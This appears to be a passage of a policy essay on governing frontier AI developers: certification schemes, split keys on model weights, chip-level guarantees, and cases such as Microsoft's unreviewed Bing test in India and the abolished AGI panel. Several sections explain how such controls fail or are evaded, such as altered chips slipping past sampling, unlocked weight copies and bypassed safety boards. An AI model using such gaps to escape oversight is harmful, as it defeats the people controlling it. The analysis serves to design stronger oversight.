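A legal privilege might be harder to replace than money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies licensed by government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing their models. If a certificate required the developer to obey its approver, a developer that disobeyed could lose that protection and would be unable to buy it back.

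Ball's scheme would need a statute. Courts would stay out of each decision, but the protection from lawsuits has value only because courts would otherwise hear them. A developer could also opt out just before a launch it cared about, or choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lax. To deter late exits, the contract with the approver could remove protection from any model already in training when the developer left.

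### Locks on weights and chips

The measures so far all depend on somebody reacting to a breach, whereas a technical lock could prevent one. The developer would keep the model's weights encrypted and split the key among, for example, itself, the council and an independent trustee, so that any two of the three would have to take part before the model could run. The developer could not start the model alone. It would have to persuade one of the others or sue for the key, and the model would stay off in the meantime. The council and the trustee could also start the model without the developer, so a rule that always required the developer's part would be safer.

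The internet's address system has used shared control of this kind since 2010. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world must attend in person before its managers can use the master key that protects the system against forged addresses. In February 2020 the managers had to postpone one of these meetings because a safe would not open. An approver for an AI model would need spare keys and a way to permit urgent repairs, or a broken lock could shut down a service that millions of people use.

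The main weakness of shared control is that the developer has the weights before anyone locks them, because it trains the model. If an unlocked copy remains on a research computer, the lock protects only the official version. Shared control also gives thieves and governments more people to pressure. It is more useful for a finished model that the developer already keeps under tight security than for one that hundreds of researchers are still changing.

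Locks on the chips themselves would also cover training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that could verify what an AI chip has done and restrict what it may do. Two countries that distrust each other could each supply one, and the chip would stop if the two processors disagreed. An international body would oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres.

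The system would depend on catching chips that somebody had secretly altered. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory slipped *n* altered chips past the other checks, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 63% for 1,000 altered chips but less than 10% for 100. Sampling would probably expose an attempt to build a large secret data centre, but it would be much less likely to expose a few altered chips, and a single one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

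Chips made without the extra processor are another gap. Aarne and Petrie would register large stocks of them and expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden ones. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could govern the most powerful models anyway. That is plausible for training, which needs very many chips, but less reassuring for a model whose weights are already public.

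Whoever controls a chip-licensing mechanism could abuse it. Aarne and Petrie warn that one group of countries might exploit a flaw in the mechanism to restrict another group's chips. A private council needs only to block a few decisions, so it should not hold such power over a company's entire computing supply. Shared keys for particular models are closer to what a council needs, and a developer could adopt them without waiting for new chips or a treaty.

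### Microsoft's Bing test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021. Once a model reached agreed capability thresholds, the board had to review it before the companies first released it or later used it in other products. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

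In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

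Roughly a year and a half after the test, a Microsoft spokesman denied that it had used any OpenAI model. After the Times published its story in June 2024, Microsoft said that "more research" had shown that Kokotajlo was right. It also said that the test was small and had later received approval. A log of which models Bing was using, open to both companies, would have settled the question in minutes.

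The arrangement also failed the breach condition. No known penalty applied to testing without approval, so *pB* was zero. OpenAI could have threatened to stop cooperating, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and accepted a further $10 billion from it in 2023. The gain from skipping the review was probably modest, but even a modest gain was enough because Microsoft risked so little by ignoring the board.

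Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, raised the test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The theory of repeated games supports her argument. If the first breach has no consequence, or is approved afterwards, both sides learn that the next one will probably have no consequence either.

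Testimony in the same lawsuit concerned who decides whether a model needs a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. This is one person's account of a private conversation, in a case brought by a competitor. But the conversation would not have mattered if a certifier had been named in advance, because Murati could have asked the certifier for a written ruling.

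Most public evidence about the board comes from 2023 or earlier. Anyone who relies on the board today should ask whether it still meets, what it has refused, and whether either company can go ahead without its approval.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had an arrangement that came much closer to replacing an adjudicator. Their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most kinds of work. After a revision in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research.

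The panel was a certifier named in advance, and its answer had automatic consequences. It could not block a model's release, so it was not an approval gate. Its question was also unusually hard, because experts disagree about what AGI means. Billions of dollars might have depended on the answer, so a losing company would have had a strong reason to sue.

According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract in April 2026. OpenAI no longer has to announce that it has reached AGI, and no independent panel remains to declare that it has. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however far the technology advances, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap.

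The change may have been good business. Exame points out that Microsoft no longer depends on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. But the two companies abolished the panel six months after creating it, before it had decided anything, and they could do so because only they were parties to the contract. A safety council or its certifier therefore needs a right to refuse changes to its own role. Otherwise, the company and its largest partner can agree to remove it.

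### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about posts on its social networks, and funds it through a separate trust. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference. Hun Sen, then prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ruled that Meta must remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

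Meta's record on individual posts shows that a company can obey an outside body for years with no judge enforcing the decisions. The breach condition suggests why. Removing one video does Meta almost no harm, while openly defying a board that it created and paid for would embarrass it. Suspending a head of government could harm Meta much more, and in the Cambodian case it had kept the right to refuse.

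Refusing to let an AI developer deploy a model would be at the expensive end of this range. The board mostly judges posts that people have already seen, and it has no power to approve the release of Meta's AI models. Its most useful features for a safety council are the separate trust and the company's duty to answer it in public, which make it easy to see when the company has disobeyed.

### What if rivals do not wait?

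A developer that accepts a gate alone has the same problem as one that pauses alone, because its rivals can get ahead each time the approver refuses. In the breach condition, competition also raises *G*, the gain from ignoring a refusal, just when the approver most needs the developer to obey. This is a serious objection to a broad gate that one company adopts alone, but a weaker one to a narrow gate, which would seldom delay anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that hospitals and banks may prefer a supplier that can show who checked its model, though they admit that this happens only if buyers ask.

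One reply is to hold rivals to the same requirement. Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). An outside approver could confirm that the safeguards were in place. Without one, each laboratory would judge its own step, and the agreement would depend on each laboratory keeping its promise.

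Even modest mutual checks have proved hard to agree on. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies drafted contracts to test each other's models before the deal collapsed. The New York clearing house supervised its member banks by agreement, so Ehsan goes too far in blaming the collapse on a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But AI developers probably have more to gain from a rival's delay than those banks had.

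The other reply is to make the gate conditional. A developer could obey refusals only after, say, four of its five main rivals had promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose similar stops, which would be activated once enough laboratories had signed. Or the developer could obey only while no rival had released a comparable model without approval. That would protect it if a rival cheated, but also give it an excuse, because management can nearly always find a rival that seems to be behaving badly. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether the condition has been met. If a rival does cheat, the developer should be free to match that one model for a fixed period, after which the gate should apply again.

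A conditional promise can also fail because of a contract with someone else. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer came close to building AGI safely first. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew. Developers that join a mutual gate should disclose every contract that could prevent them from obeying it.

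Mutual and conditional gates both need much more monitoring than a gate at one company. Monitors have to know which large training runs are under way, which models each company uses internally, and whether a new product contains a model that no approver has cleared. Little of this appears in press releases, so monitors would need staff inside each laboratory and records from cloud providers and chip owners. Ball points out that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share such information directly, so an independent body should collect it and tell the others only whether each developer has complied.

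How quickly monitors detect a violation matters as much as their access. Suppose a developer gains $50 million for each week that it secretly uses an unapproved model. It gains $200 million if monitors discover this after four weeks, and $450 million if they take nine, roughly the time between the first warning signs at OpenAI in May and the audit that explained them in July. The bond or other penalty has to grow with the delay, and rivals that expect slow detection will be tempted to cheat first.

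Monitors will also accuse innocent developers. If they check five developers every month and wrongly report a breach in 1% of checks, the chance of at least one false report in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. An agreement that collapsed at the first report would be unlikely to last two years, even if everyone kept to it. The accused developer should have a few days to answer the report before its rivals may respond, and their response should end automatically unless the monitors confirm the breach.

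Foreign developers are the hardest part of the objection to answer. Amodei has said that the need to keep a lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have inspected each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates, whereas a company can copy a model in minutes and run it in any large data centre. An international approval requirement would probably have to begin with chips and the buildings that hold them, because inspectors can count those.
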